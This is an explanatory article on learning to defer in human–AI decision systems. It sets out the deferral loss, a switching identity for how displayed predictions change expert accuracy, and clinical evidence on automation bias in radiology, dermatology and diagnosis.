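# Automation bias in learning to defer: what happens when experts see the model's prediction before deciding

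## Learning to defer and its assumption that the expert decides alone

In learning to defer, a machine learning model decides some cases itself and passes the rest to a human expert, such as a radiologist or a content moderator. Training shapes both the model's predictions and the choice of which cases to pass on. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) named the approach in *Predict Responsibly*. They built on work about classifiers that may decline to answer, which C. K. Chow began in the 1950s with character recognition systems.

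Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output too readily and so repeat its errors. Psychologists described it in the 1990s, mainly in studies of aircraft cockpits. It matters in learning to defer when a system passes a case to an expert and also shows the expert the model's prediction. Most of the mathematics of learning to defer assumes that the expert answers as if there were no model. But an expert who has seen the prediction may answer differently, and on deferred cases the prediction is more likely than usual to be wrong.

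### A classifier, a rejector and a radiologist

For example, a hospital might check chest X-rays for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. A *classifier*, $h$, takes an image $x$ and labels it "pneumothorax" or "clear". A *rejector*, $r$, takes the same image and returns 0 or 1. If it returns 0, the classifier's label stands and no radiologist reads the X-ray. If it returns 1, the system defers to the *expert*, in this case a radiologist, whose answer $m$ becomes the decision. The radiologist may know things that aren't in the image, such as the patient's history.

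Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, had services of this kind in mind, with the model doing triage as a step towards fuller automation. They score the system by its errors, whoever makes them. Let $y$ be the true label, and let $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equal 1 when the statement in the brackets holds and 0 when it does not. The system loss is

$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq y]\,\mathbf{1}[r(x)=0]\;+\;\mathbf{1}[m\neq y]\,\mathbf{1}[r(x)=1]\Big].$$

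The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over patients and the radiologist's answers. A kept film adds one to the loss if the classifier is wrong, and a deferred film adds one if the radiologist is wrong. A hospital that considers a missed pneumothorax worse than a false alarm can give the miss a larger weight, and it can add a penalty for using the radiologist's time.

To find the best policy, take one image at a time. If the service keeps the image, it can do no better than report the more probable label, and it will be right with probability $\max_y P(Y=y\mid x)$. If it defers, it will be right with probability $P(M=Y\mid x)$, which is the radiologist's accuracy on films that look like this one. The service should therefore defer when

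$$P(M=Y\mid x)\;\geq\;\max_y P(Y=y\mid x),$$

that is, when the expert's chance of being right is at least as high as the model's.

Suppose the classifier has a 70% chance of being right on a hazy film, and radiologists get 85% of such films right. The film should go to a radiologist. On a film taken at an awkward angle, the classifier may have only a 60% chance, but it should still decide if radiologists get just 55% of such films right. A classifier with an ordinary reject option and a 75% confidence threshold would decline to classify both films, because the threshold doesn't depend on how accurate the radiologist is. Madras and colleagues give the example of a skin cancer model that does badly on non-pigmented melanoma but should still answer if the doctor does worse. They also proved that learning to defer is equivalent to using a reject option when the expert's loss is the same on every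 case.

### Learning the rule from recorded answers

A designer has to estimate the two probabilities, or at least which is larger, from data. Madras and colleagues trained a network that outputs a prediction and a probability $\pi$ of deferring for each case. The loss on a case is $(1-\pi)$ times the model's loss plus $\pi$ times the expert's. Training therefore raises $\pi$ where the expert's recorded answers have a lower loss than the model's, and lowers it where they have a higher loss. Madras and colleagues take the expert's answers as given and describe the function that produced them as "a fixed, unknown black-box".

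Decision records from real experts were hard to obtain, so Madras and colleagues simulated the experts. They took two public datasets, one on reoffending by criminal defendants and one on patients' illnesses, and trained a separate network, with access to one extra fact about each person, to act as the expert. In one experiment they made this expert inconsistent by flipping its answers with 30% probability on a subgroup, which in the criminal data was the younger defendants. As expected from the theory, the deferring system sent the expert fewer cases from the unreliable subgroup and more from the reliable one than a reject-option system did.

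Mozannar and Sontag worked from triples $(x, y, m)$: an image, its true label and the answer an expert gave to it. The system loss jumps between 0 and 1, which leaves gradient-based training with no slope to follow, so they replaced it with a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. The network gets one extra output, "defer", beside its outputs for the labels, and a softmax function converts all the outputs into positive shares $p$ that add up to one. The surrogate loss on a training case is

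$$-\log p_y(x)\;-\;\mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\log p_{\text{defer}}(x).$$

The network lowers its loss by putting weight on the true label and, when the expert got the case right, on "defer" as well. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the share of label $y$ settles at $P(Y=y\mid x)/(1+P(M=Y\mid x))$ and the share of "defer" at $P(M=Y\mid x)/(1+P(M=Y\mid x))$. For the hazy film, where the model has a 0.70 chance of being right and the radiologist 0.85, the shares are 0.38 for the likelier label, 0.16 for the other and 0.46 for "defer". "Defer" has the largest share, so the film goes to the radiologist, as the optimal rule requires. Statisticians call a surrogate *consistent* when minimising it leads to the optimal rule in this way.

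Another experiment tested the method on CheXpert, a collection of more than 224,000 chest radiographs, again with a simulated expert. The expert was made more accurate on radiographs that showed support devices, on the assumption that a radiologist would know more about those patients' history. In the version plotted in most detail, the expert was always right on radiographs with devices and right 70% of the time on the others. For all five findings tested, the combined system outscored two rival methods at every deferral rate.

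Later work has mostly refined the training. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) recounts researchers' finding that minimising a surrogate from this family may fail to find an error-free classifier and rejector, even when such a pair exists among those of the chosen type. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) distinguishes joint training of the classifier and rejector from a two-stage procedure, which learns only the deferral rule for an existing classifier, such as one a hospital has bought. In both procedures, as in Mozannar and Sontag's work, $m$ is an answer that somebody recorded before the system existed.

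### The expert's answer as a function of the display

The formulas so far leave out what the radiologist sees in addition to the film. Let $s$ be this display, and let $M(s)$ be the radiologist's answer after seeing it. The display may be empty ($s = \varnothing$), only a notice that the model has deferred, the model's label, or the label with a confidence score. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) use a similar setup in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, in which the distribution of expert answers depends on the displayed signal.

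Here $M(\varnothing)$ is the radiologist's *unaided judgment*, and $M(h(x))$, the answer after seeing the model's label, is an *aided judgment*. *Deferral with display* means passing on the film with the model's prediction, and *deferral without display* means passing on the film without it.

Standard training uses $M(\varnothing)$. The hospital then runs the resulting rule with whatever display its software provides, and the loss that the designers calculated is the loss the hospital gets if

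$$M(s)=M(\varnothing).$$

A weaker condition would be enough. Only the expert's accuracy enters the 0–1 loss, so the calculation still holds if $P(M(s)=Y\mid x)$ equals $P(M(\varnothing)=Y\mid x)$ for each kind of film. The loss would not change if radiologists changed many answers under the model's influence but corrected errors as often as they introduced them. Whether the corrections and new errors balance on deferred cases depends on arithmetic as well as psychology, and the switching identity below gives the arithmetic.

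The assumption suited the setting in which the theory began. Mozannar and Sontag distinguish models that assist a human decision-maker from models that take over some of the decisions, and their framework covers the second kind. In Madras and colleagues' scheme, the decision-maker also makes its own decision after the model passes, though they grant that a realistic task can be more interactive. But a hospital could easily want a model that does both. The classifier has already computed a label and a score for every film, including those it defers, and displaying them takes almost no extra work. Hiding them from the person who has to decide may even seem wasteful.

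In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) observed that most earlier research assumed that people behave the same way in a human–AI team as they do alone. Five years later, Gao and colleagues still find that many theoretical models treat the human response as independent of how the advice is presented.

Hiding the label does not quite restore $M(\varnothing)$ either. *Selective prediction* means withholding a model's prediction on cases where it is likely to be wrong or unhelpful. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested it on 259 clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They point out that a doctor who has read "the model defers to you" is in a different position from a doctor who has no model. The doctor learns from the notice that the case was judged hard.

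The composition of the queue may also matter. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) ran three deferral methods on a chest X-ray dataset in which the rarer class made up 3.21% of the training images. When the methods aimed to defer about a tenth of all films, they deferred between 38% and 48% of the films in the rare class. A radiologist working through this queue sees rare-class films far more often than the radiologists who supplied the training labels did, and Pesenti and colleagues link lopsided queues to lower accuracy in a study of 226 people. So the expert's answer can depend on the deferral policy even when the expert sees only the film. The rest of the argument leaves this effect out and concerns only the displayed prediction.

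### Why recorded labels cannot test the assumption

The training triples contain only $M(\varnothing)$, the expert's answer without a model's prediction. Radiologists, or more often crowdworkers labelling photographs, gave these answers, in many cases before anyone had built the model. A learning algorithm can estimate from such data how accurate experts are on each kind of case, but not how seeing a prediction would have changed their answers. More data of the same kind would not help, because it would not include any answers given after seeing a prediction.

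Evaluation on fresh cases usually does not expose the problem, because it relies on the same kind of record. In the usual procedure, as Jabbour and colleagues describe it, researchers collect the model's decisions and the humans' decisions separately on all cases, then simulate the team by selecting whose decision counts in each case. The simulated expert is therefore unaided, and the team's reported accuracy rests on the assumption that the expert decides alone. Bondi and colleagues show this in particular studies. Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar evaluated a deferral system in 2020 on historical human labels. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi recruited people online to label data for theirs in 2021, but these people did not know the model's prediction or that any case had been deferred, so their answers resemble historical labels.

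Once the hospital displays predictions on deferred films, its logs contain the radiologists' answers after seeing the prediction, $M(h(x))$, but not their unaided answers, $M(\varnothing)$. If the radiologists turn out to be less accurate than the designers forecast, the hospital can't tell from these logs whether the display misled them or the films were harder than expected. To find out, it has to vary the display, for instance by withholding the prediction on a random half of the deferred films, or record an unaided answer before showing the prediction.

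### Automation bias and anchoring

Older research examined what people do with a machine's advice when they could check it. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, studied airline pilots in simulated flights and used the term for errors that arise when automated cues serve as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Pilots who felt accountable for their performance double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Pilots also tended to falsely remember seeing cues they expected to see.

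The errors come in two kinds. In an *error of omission*, a person fails to notice a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. In an *error of commission*, a person follows an automated instruction without checking it against other information, or despite contradictory information. In the X-ray service, a radiologist commits an error of omission by overlooking a small pneumothorax that the software did not mark. A radiologist commits an error of commission by dropping a correct reading of "clear" because the software marked a pneumothorax.

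In a study that Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA on research with Kathleen Mosier, 80 undergraduates performed a simulated flying task in which they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times, although the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not. They estimated the aid's reliability at about 82%, below its actual 94%, so their errors did not come from a belief that it was infallible.

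Even so, students with the aid averaged 88.67 correct responses out of 100, against 83.68 for students without it. Following a machine that is right 94% of the time is a good habit on average, and it does harm only on the few events where the machine fails. A system that defers removes most of the cases the machine gets right and leaves the expert with cases on which it often fails. The level of trust that worked well for the expert on ordinary cases will therefore work badly on these.

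Warnings have had mixed success against automation bias. In a second experiment, Skitka varied the training of 144 students, some of whom worked in pairs. Teaching them about errors of omission and commission cut errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not reduce errors of omission. Neither working in pairs nor adding the word "Verify" to each automated instruction made a difference. *Article 14* of the EU AI Act nonetheless relies partly on awareness, requiring that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to remain aware of automation bias.

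*Anchoring* is a broader idea from the psychology of judgment. It means that a value seen first pulls a later judgment towards it. The value need not come from a machine, and the person need not trust it. A radiologist who would have estimated a 40% chance of pneumothorax from the film alone, but estimates 65% after reading "pneumothorax: 80%", has been anchored. Automation bias concerns the source of the advice and the checking that people skip because of it, while anchoring concerns the order in which information arrives. When a radiologist sees a prediction before looking at the film, both can push the same way, and an experiment that compares only aided with unaided answers cannot separate the two effects. Pesenti and colleagues, for example, describe the effect that Bondi and colleagues found as anchoring. The mechanism doesn't immediately affect the accuracy of the service, which depends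 on how often the radiologist ends up adopting the model's answer, and on which films.

### The switching identity

Suppose the hospital now displays the model's label on every deferred film. With two possible labels, the model and the unaided radiologist either agree, in which case both are right or both are wrong, or disagree, in which case only one of them is right. Assume that a radiologist who already agrees with the model keeps the same answer after seeing its prediction. Accuracy can then change only on films where the two disagree.

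Call the share of disagreements in which the radiologist drops the unaided answer for the model's the *switching rate*, $\sigma$. It can differ between films on which the model is right, $\sigma_{\text{right}}$, and films on which it is wrong, $\sigma_{\text{wrong}}$. Each switch to a right prediction rescues an answer that would have been wrong, and each switch to a wrong prediction spoils one that would have been right. The change in the expert's accuracy is the rescued share minus the spoiled share:

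$$\Delta = P(\text{model right, expert wrong})\,\sigma_{\text{right}}\;-\;P(\text{model wrong, expert right})\,\sigma_{\text{wrong}}.$$

"Expert" here means the unaided expert, and the probabilities refer to deferred cases. The identity follows from counting cases, so it holds whatever psychological process makes experts switch. It does assume that experts keep their answer when the model agrees with it, and a suspicious radiologist might instead change an answer because the model shares it. With three or more labels, it would also need terms for experts who switch to an answer that is neither their own nor the model's.

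The optimal deferral rule has a direct bearing on the two probabilities. The unaided expert's accuracy is the probability that both are right plus the probability that only the expert is right. The model's accuracy is the probability that both are right plus the probability that only the model is right. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\text{expert accuracy}-\text{model accuracy}=P(\text{model wrong, expert right})-P(\text{model right, expert wrong}).$$

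The rule defers a film when the left-hand side is zero or more. It therefore selects films on which a displayed prediction could spoil a correct answer at least as often as it could rescue a wrong one. A displayed prediction could help most on films where the model tends to be right and the radiologist wrong, but the rejector keeps those films for the model, so no radiologist sees them.

A model can be much less accurate on the cases it defers than on those it keeps. In the wildlife-photograph task that Bondi and colleagues studied, the model was 97.8% accurate on the images it kept and 57.7% accurate on those it deferred. They also explain why its wrong predictions had more room to influence people than its right ones. People mostly agree with the model already when it is right, so seeing its prediction can change few of their answers. More people disagree with it when it is wrong, so more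 of them can be swayed.

A worked example shows the size of the effect. Of 1,000 chest films, the service keeps 800, and the classifier is right on 95% of them, which makes 760. It defers the other 200. On these the model would be right half the time and the unaided radiologist 70% of the time, as follows:

| The 200 deferred films | Radiologist alone right | Radiologist alone wrong |
|---|---|---|
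| Model right | 80 | 20 |
| Model wrong | 60 | 40 |

Without seeing the model's prediction, the radiologist gets 80 + 60 = 140 deferred films right. Adding the other 760 correct films gives 900 out of 1,000, or 90.0%. A simulation on recorded labels would give this figure.

Suppose the radiologist now sees the model's label and switches to it in 40% of disagreements, whether or not the model is right. Switching corrects 8 of the 20 films that only the model had right, but introduces errors on 24 of the 60 that only the radiologist had right. The radiologist's accuracy on the deferred films falls from 70% (140 correct) to 62% (124 correct), and the accuracy of the whole system falls from 90.0% to 88.4%.

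The service still does better than full automation, which would score 86.0%. But the radiologist was adding 40 correct films to what the model could do alone, and the display gives back 16 of them, which is 40%. The match with the switching rate is no accident. When the two switching rates are equal, the identity reduces to

$$\Delta=-\sigma\times(\text{expert accuracy}-\text{model accuracy}),$$

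so display removes a fraction $\sigma$ of whatever advantage the expert had over the model. The better the rejector is at finding films on which the radiologist is the stronger reader, the more there is to lose.

Equal switching rates are a simplification, and showing the prediction can help if the expert is discerning enough. In the example, films that only the radiologist had right outnumber films that only the model had right by three to one. To break even, the radiologist must be three times as likely to switch when the model is right as when it is wrong, for example 60% against 20%. That is difficult but possible on films that are hard for everyone. A radiologist who knows the patient's history may recognise a bad prediction, and a confidence score may help if it separates good predictions from bad ones within the deferred group. Whether the radiologist is discerning enough can't be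 derived from the identity and has to be measured, either by collecting both an unaided and an aided answer or by a randomised comparison between the two conditions.

Showing the expert the model's prediction can also make the deferral rule wrong. Suppose that, because a radiologist's time is limited, deferring a film is worthwhile only if it raises accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. On some films, the unaided radiologist is 15 points more accurate than the model, so a rule trained on unaided answers defers them. But if the radiologist sees the model's prediction and switches to it in 40% of disagreements, the advantage shrinks to 9 points, and it would be better to let the model decide. For this reason, methods that don't assume the expert decides alone choose together whether to defer and what to show the expert.

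## How wrong predictions pull clinicians' decisions

Clinicians are usually less accurate after seeing a wrong prediction than after seeing a right one. Researchers have found this with mammograms, chest X-rays, brain scans and written case histories, but their estimates of the effect range from almost nothing to 60 percentage points, partly because they made different comparisons. Some researchers recorded what clinicians decided without a prediction. Others showed a prediction with every case and compared clinicians' accuracy when the prediction was right and when it was wrong.

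The switching rates defined above help in reading a comparison of right with wrong predictions. Suppose clinicians working alone would get a share $a$ of the cases right, whichever prediction they were about to see. Right predictions raise their accuracy to $a+(1-a)\,\sigma_{\text{right}}$, and wrong ones lower it to $a\,(1-\sigma_{\text{wrong}})$. The difference is

$$\text{gap}=(1-a)\,\sigma_{\text{right}}+a\,\sigma_{\text{wrong}},$$

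a weighted average of the two switching rates. The gap measures how readily clinicians adopt a prediction, good or bad. It overstates the damage from wrong predictions, because part of it is the benefit of right ones.

### Radiologists and suggested diagnoses

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed a new AI system was suggesting categories, but the experimenters had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, which gave the system some credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

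| Radiologists | Number | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than the others but still misread most of the mammograms that came with them. They had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to the RSNA press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

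Nobody read the mammograms without a suggestion, so the results don't show how many correct answers the wrong suggestions changed. A rough estimate is possible if each group switched equally often to right and wrong suggestions and the two sets of mammograms were equally hard. Each group's switching rate is then the gap between its accuracy with right suggestions and with wrong ones, and the three groups' unaided accuracies would be about 49%, 57% and 72%. Wrong suggestions would have lowered these by 30, 32 and 27 points. On these assumptions, the very experienced radiologists switched much less often but lost nearly as much accuracy, because more of their unaided answers were correct.

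*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar earlier experiment with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine. Each participant diagnosed eight chest X-rays using a short case description and a suggested diagnosis. Six of the suggestions were right and two were wrong. The cases with wrong suggestions were chosen at random, so neither kind of advice went to harder cases on average. Radiologists were about 40 percentage points more accurate after right advice than after wrong advice, and the other physicians about 38 points. If each group switched equally often to right and wrong advice, its switching rate was close to the 40% in the worked example above.

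Individual physicians differed widely from these averages. Among the radiologists, 28% gave a wrong diagnosis on both of the wrongly advised cases, and another 28% got both right. Among the other physicians, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right. Gaube and colleagues call physicians who got both wrong "susceptible", although some of them might have missed the same diagnoses without any advice. Gaps were large on two X-rays with disease behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where readers often overlook it.

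Human experts wrote all the advice, but some participants read that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but the label made no significant difference to their accuracy. A hospital therefore can't predict how much a system will influence its radiologists by asking whether they trust it. The result also suggests that much of the influence comes from seeing any suggested answer first, as in anchoring, and has little to do with special trust in AI.

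### Wrong predictions compared with no prediction

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) measured the harm from wrong predictions directly, using clinicians' unaided judgments as a baseline. The 457 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants at US hospitals. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and chest radiographs, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. Two cases had no prediction, three had predictions from a standard model, and three had predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, according to Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI,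 despite explanations*.

The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without a model. The standard model raised it by 2.9 points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3 points (95% confidence interval 7.2 to 15.5). The biased model therefore led clinicians to get wrong at least 15% of the answers they would otherwise have gotten right. This is a smaller effect than in the mammography experiment. The clinicians had a history and laboratory results to check the prediction against, which may have helped, and the biased model was not necessarily wrong about all three diseases.

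Two mammography experiments used real errors made by commercial software. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one that Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham published in July 2026. Ten readers examined 60 mammograms alone and, six weeks later, with software that marked suspicious areas. The software missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked something harmless in 14 others. For the cancers the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% alone to 39% with the software. Eye-tracking cameras also recorded slightly fewer and shorter fixations on these images when readers used the software. The readers were making errors of omission, overlooking cancers that the software had not marked.

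False alarms from the software had the opposite effect. Among healthy women whose mammograms it had marked, the share that readers correctly cleared (their specificity) rose from 21% to 39%. In one published example, six of the ten readers wanted to recall a healthy woman when they read her mammogram without the software. Only two did after the software had marked three areas with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. The low scores may have reassured them. So a false alarm can improve a reader's decision if the reader was even more suspicious before seeing it.

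*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) found the same shift on a larger set of mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. Three radiologists read the mammograms in pairs and discussed the suspicious ones, first without software and then, six weeks later, with commercial software. With the software, their sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% and their specificity rose from 67% to 86%. The software alone had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 96%, so the radiologists moved towards it on both measures.

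Whether this was an improvement depends on the loss function. The number of correct decisions rose from 562 to 610 out of 758, a clear gain under the 0–1 loss. But with the software, the radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had found alone and found only 16 that they had missed alone. Overall, they found 23 fewer cancers and raised 71 fewer false alarms. On this set of mammograms, a hospital that considers a missed cancer more than about three times as bad as a false alarm would prefer the radiologists without the software.

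### Experience and training

Experience seems to protect clinicians from wrong predictions, though not reliably. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI annotations. On scans where the software had marked a harmless structure as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers gave the rating "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the annotation and in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

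*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) compared ten radiology residents in their first three years with ten in their last two. All had completed a rotation in breast imaging. They read 15 invented case reports without images, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. On average, half of the estimates were deliberately wrong. Junior residents recommended the right next step in 77% of cases with a good estimate and 45% of cases with a wrong one, compared with 91% and 89% for senior residents. Seniors also reported far less confidence in the wrong estimates than juniors did, so they had evidently noticed a problem.

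Together with the mammography results, this suggests that experience helps most when a clinician knows the particular kind of case well enough to recognise a bad prediction. That makes the effect harder to forecast for deferred cases. Ideally, a rejector defers cases on which the expert is strong, and the expert may also be better at spotting the model's errors on those cases. But deferred cases may also be hard for everyone, leaving even a senior radiologist with little to check the prediction against.

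Wrong AI predictions hardly changed physicians' accuracy in a study of skin disease, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026). The study asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose conditions from photographs. Each saw 12 cases, with predictions that were right about 79% of the time. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases before they saw the AI prediction, and the predictions raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports Xu's explanation for the small effect of wrong predictions: clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training.

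The physicians' low starting accuracy, rather than their expertise, could explain why wrong predictions reduced it so little. Physicians who get 11.5% of cases right can lose at most 11.5 points, and at a switching rate of 40% they would lose fewer than five. Replacing one wrong diagnosis with another doesn't lower accuracy, even if the physician followed the AI uncritically. As further evidence for expertise, Xu and colleagues report that 320 medical students given the same task relied on the predictions more than the physicians did. However, they classed people as deferential if they got every case with a wrong prediction wrong, and less skilled people will do that more often even if the AI doesn't influence them.

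Wrong AI recommendations can mislead even physicians trained to evaluate them critically. In their 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training that included the critical evaluation of AI output. All of them diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unaltered, and for the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. Blinded assessors scored the physicians' reasoning. The group with the errors averaged 73.3%, against 84.9% for the other group, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss there was about twice as large, or 28 points.

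So wrong predictions influenced these physicians despite their training, even when consulting the AI was optional. The training may still have helped, but Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, that the trial cannot show how much because it had no untrained group. The trial also had no group working without AI.

### Explanations and probabilities

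An explanation could help clinicians reject a bad prediction by exposing bad reasons for it. Jabbour and colleagues tested this by showing about half of their participants heatmaps of the parts of the chest radiograph that had influenced the model. For the biased models, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 9.1 points with heatmaps and 11.3 points without them. This difference of 2.3 points (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2) could easily be due to chance. In a later study of selective prediction, the group tried withholding doubtful predictions instead.

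Heatmaps also added little when the model was accurate. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of research on explanations, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI prediction. It was 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

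Xu and colleagues compared more kinds of explanation, and their clearest results come from 623 members of the public who tried to tell melanoma from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 images, and the AI's prediction was wrong on two of them. Without the AI, participants were right 69.7% of the time. The last column of the table, calculated from the reported changes, gives the share of wrong predictions at which gains and losses would cancel out.

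| Shown with the prediction | Change when it was right | Change when it was wrong | Break-even share of wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | 37% |
| Heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | 38% |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | 39% |
| Written explanation from a language model | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | 39% |

A written explanation made people follow the AI more whether the AI was right or wrong, and in nearly the same proportion, so they did not become noticeably better at telling good predictions from bad. Primary care physicians, by contrast, gained most from a prediction with no explanation and least from one with a written explanation, though the difference was not significant.

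Dratsch et al. and Gaube et al. both suggest showing how confident the system is. None of the experiments here compared a bare category with a probability, so they can't show whether this would work. They do show that a number alone doesn't stop people from following wrong predictions. In the skin-lesion study, people who saw only a confidence score still lost 14.6 points to wrong predictions. In the breast-imaging study, junior residents followed wrong percentages, but those percentages could not have served as a warning because they were themselves the planted errors, 33 to 80 points away from the good estimates.

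Another trial, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, would test signals of this kind. Its registry entry, dated March 2026, describes a plan to recruit 50 physicians who would use ChatGPT-5.1. The intervention combines an "anchor" for the system's baseline accuracy with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. Comparing physicians who get both with physicians who get neither would not show which one caused any difference.

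### Do planted errors exaggerate the harm?

Sánchez objects to applying these figures to practice. An error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use. The mammography system in that experiment was also simulated, and a wrong reading would not harm a patient. In the other experiments, researchers planted errors in a sixth to a half of the cases with predictions, or selected cases so that a commercial system's errors were common.

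The best evidence on the other side comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden to AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists. As Sánchez recounts, AI-supported reading detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual method. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% with the usual method, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds, were slightly rarer with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76), but the difference could be due to chance. These results already reflect any cancers that radiologists missed because they relied on the software.

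MASAI compared two ways of organising screening, one of which cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, so it did not isolate the effect of displaying a prediction. Its totals also don't show how radiologists did on the cancers that the software missed. Overall sensitivity could rise a lot even if they did much worse on those cancers. In an invented example, the software marks 85 of 100 cancers. Radiologists working alone find 66 of those 85 and 8 of the other 15, or 74 in all. With the software, they find 77 of the 85 but only 4 of the 15, or 81 in all. Sensitivity rises about as much as in MASAI, but radiologists now miss half of the unmarked cancers they would have found alone. That drop is similar to the one that Chen's team measured.

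Planted errors therefore distort a tool's average effect much more than its effect on a case where it is wrong. In the 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues, the standard model's benefit would outweigh the biased model's harm if the biased model supplied fewer than about one in five predictions. According to an editorial published with the study and quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, automation bias may benefit patients in settings where the model performs well.

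The experiments could also understate the harm if frequent errors make clinicians wary of the system's predictions. Radiologists have little reason to check a system that is nearly always right, and the students in Skitka's flying task followed most of the wrong instructions from such an aid. On the other hand, participants in an online study may check less carefully than they would with a real patient. The mix of cases can also affect how radiologists read. Before they saw any AI output, the radiologists in the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 67%, whereas the original screening readers of the same mammograms had 61% and 98%. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the study radiologists gradually realising that cancer was common in the set.

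Clinicians can also make too little use of a good model. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with access failed to adopt many of its answers that would have helped, which would mean a low $\sigma_{\text{right}}$ in the switching identity.

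Long use of a model might even change what clinicians do without one. In a Polish study that Sánchez also reviews, 19 experienced endoscopists found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before their centres introduced AI detection, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods without a control group, so a change in patients could explain the drop. If the effect is real, expert labels collected before a system was introduced would gradually become a poor guide even to clinicians' unaided judgment.

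The objection about planted errors is much weaker for deferral with display, because a rejector concentrates the model's errors in the cases it passes on. In Bondi and colleagues' wildlife task, the model was wrong on 42% of deferred images, which is within the range of these experiments and far above the rate in routine screening. Based on the figures for the public in the skin-lesion study, if 5% of predictions were wrong, showing a prediction with a written explanation would raise accuracy by 11.7 points, and showing one with only a confidence score would raise it by 7.4. If 42% were wrong and people responded in the same way, each would lower accuracy by about 1.1 points.

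## Content moderation and fact-checking with a displayed prediction

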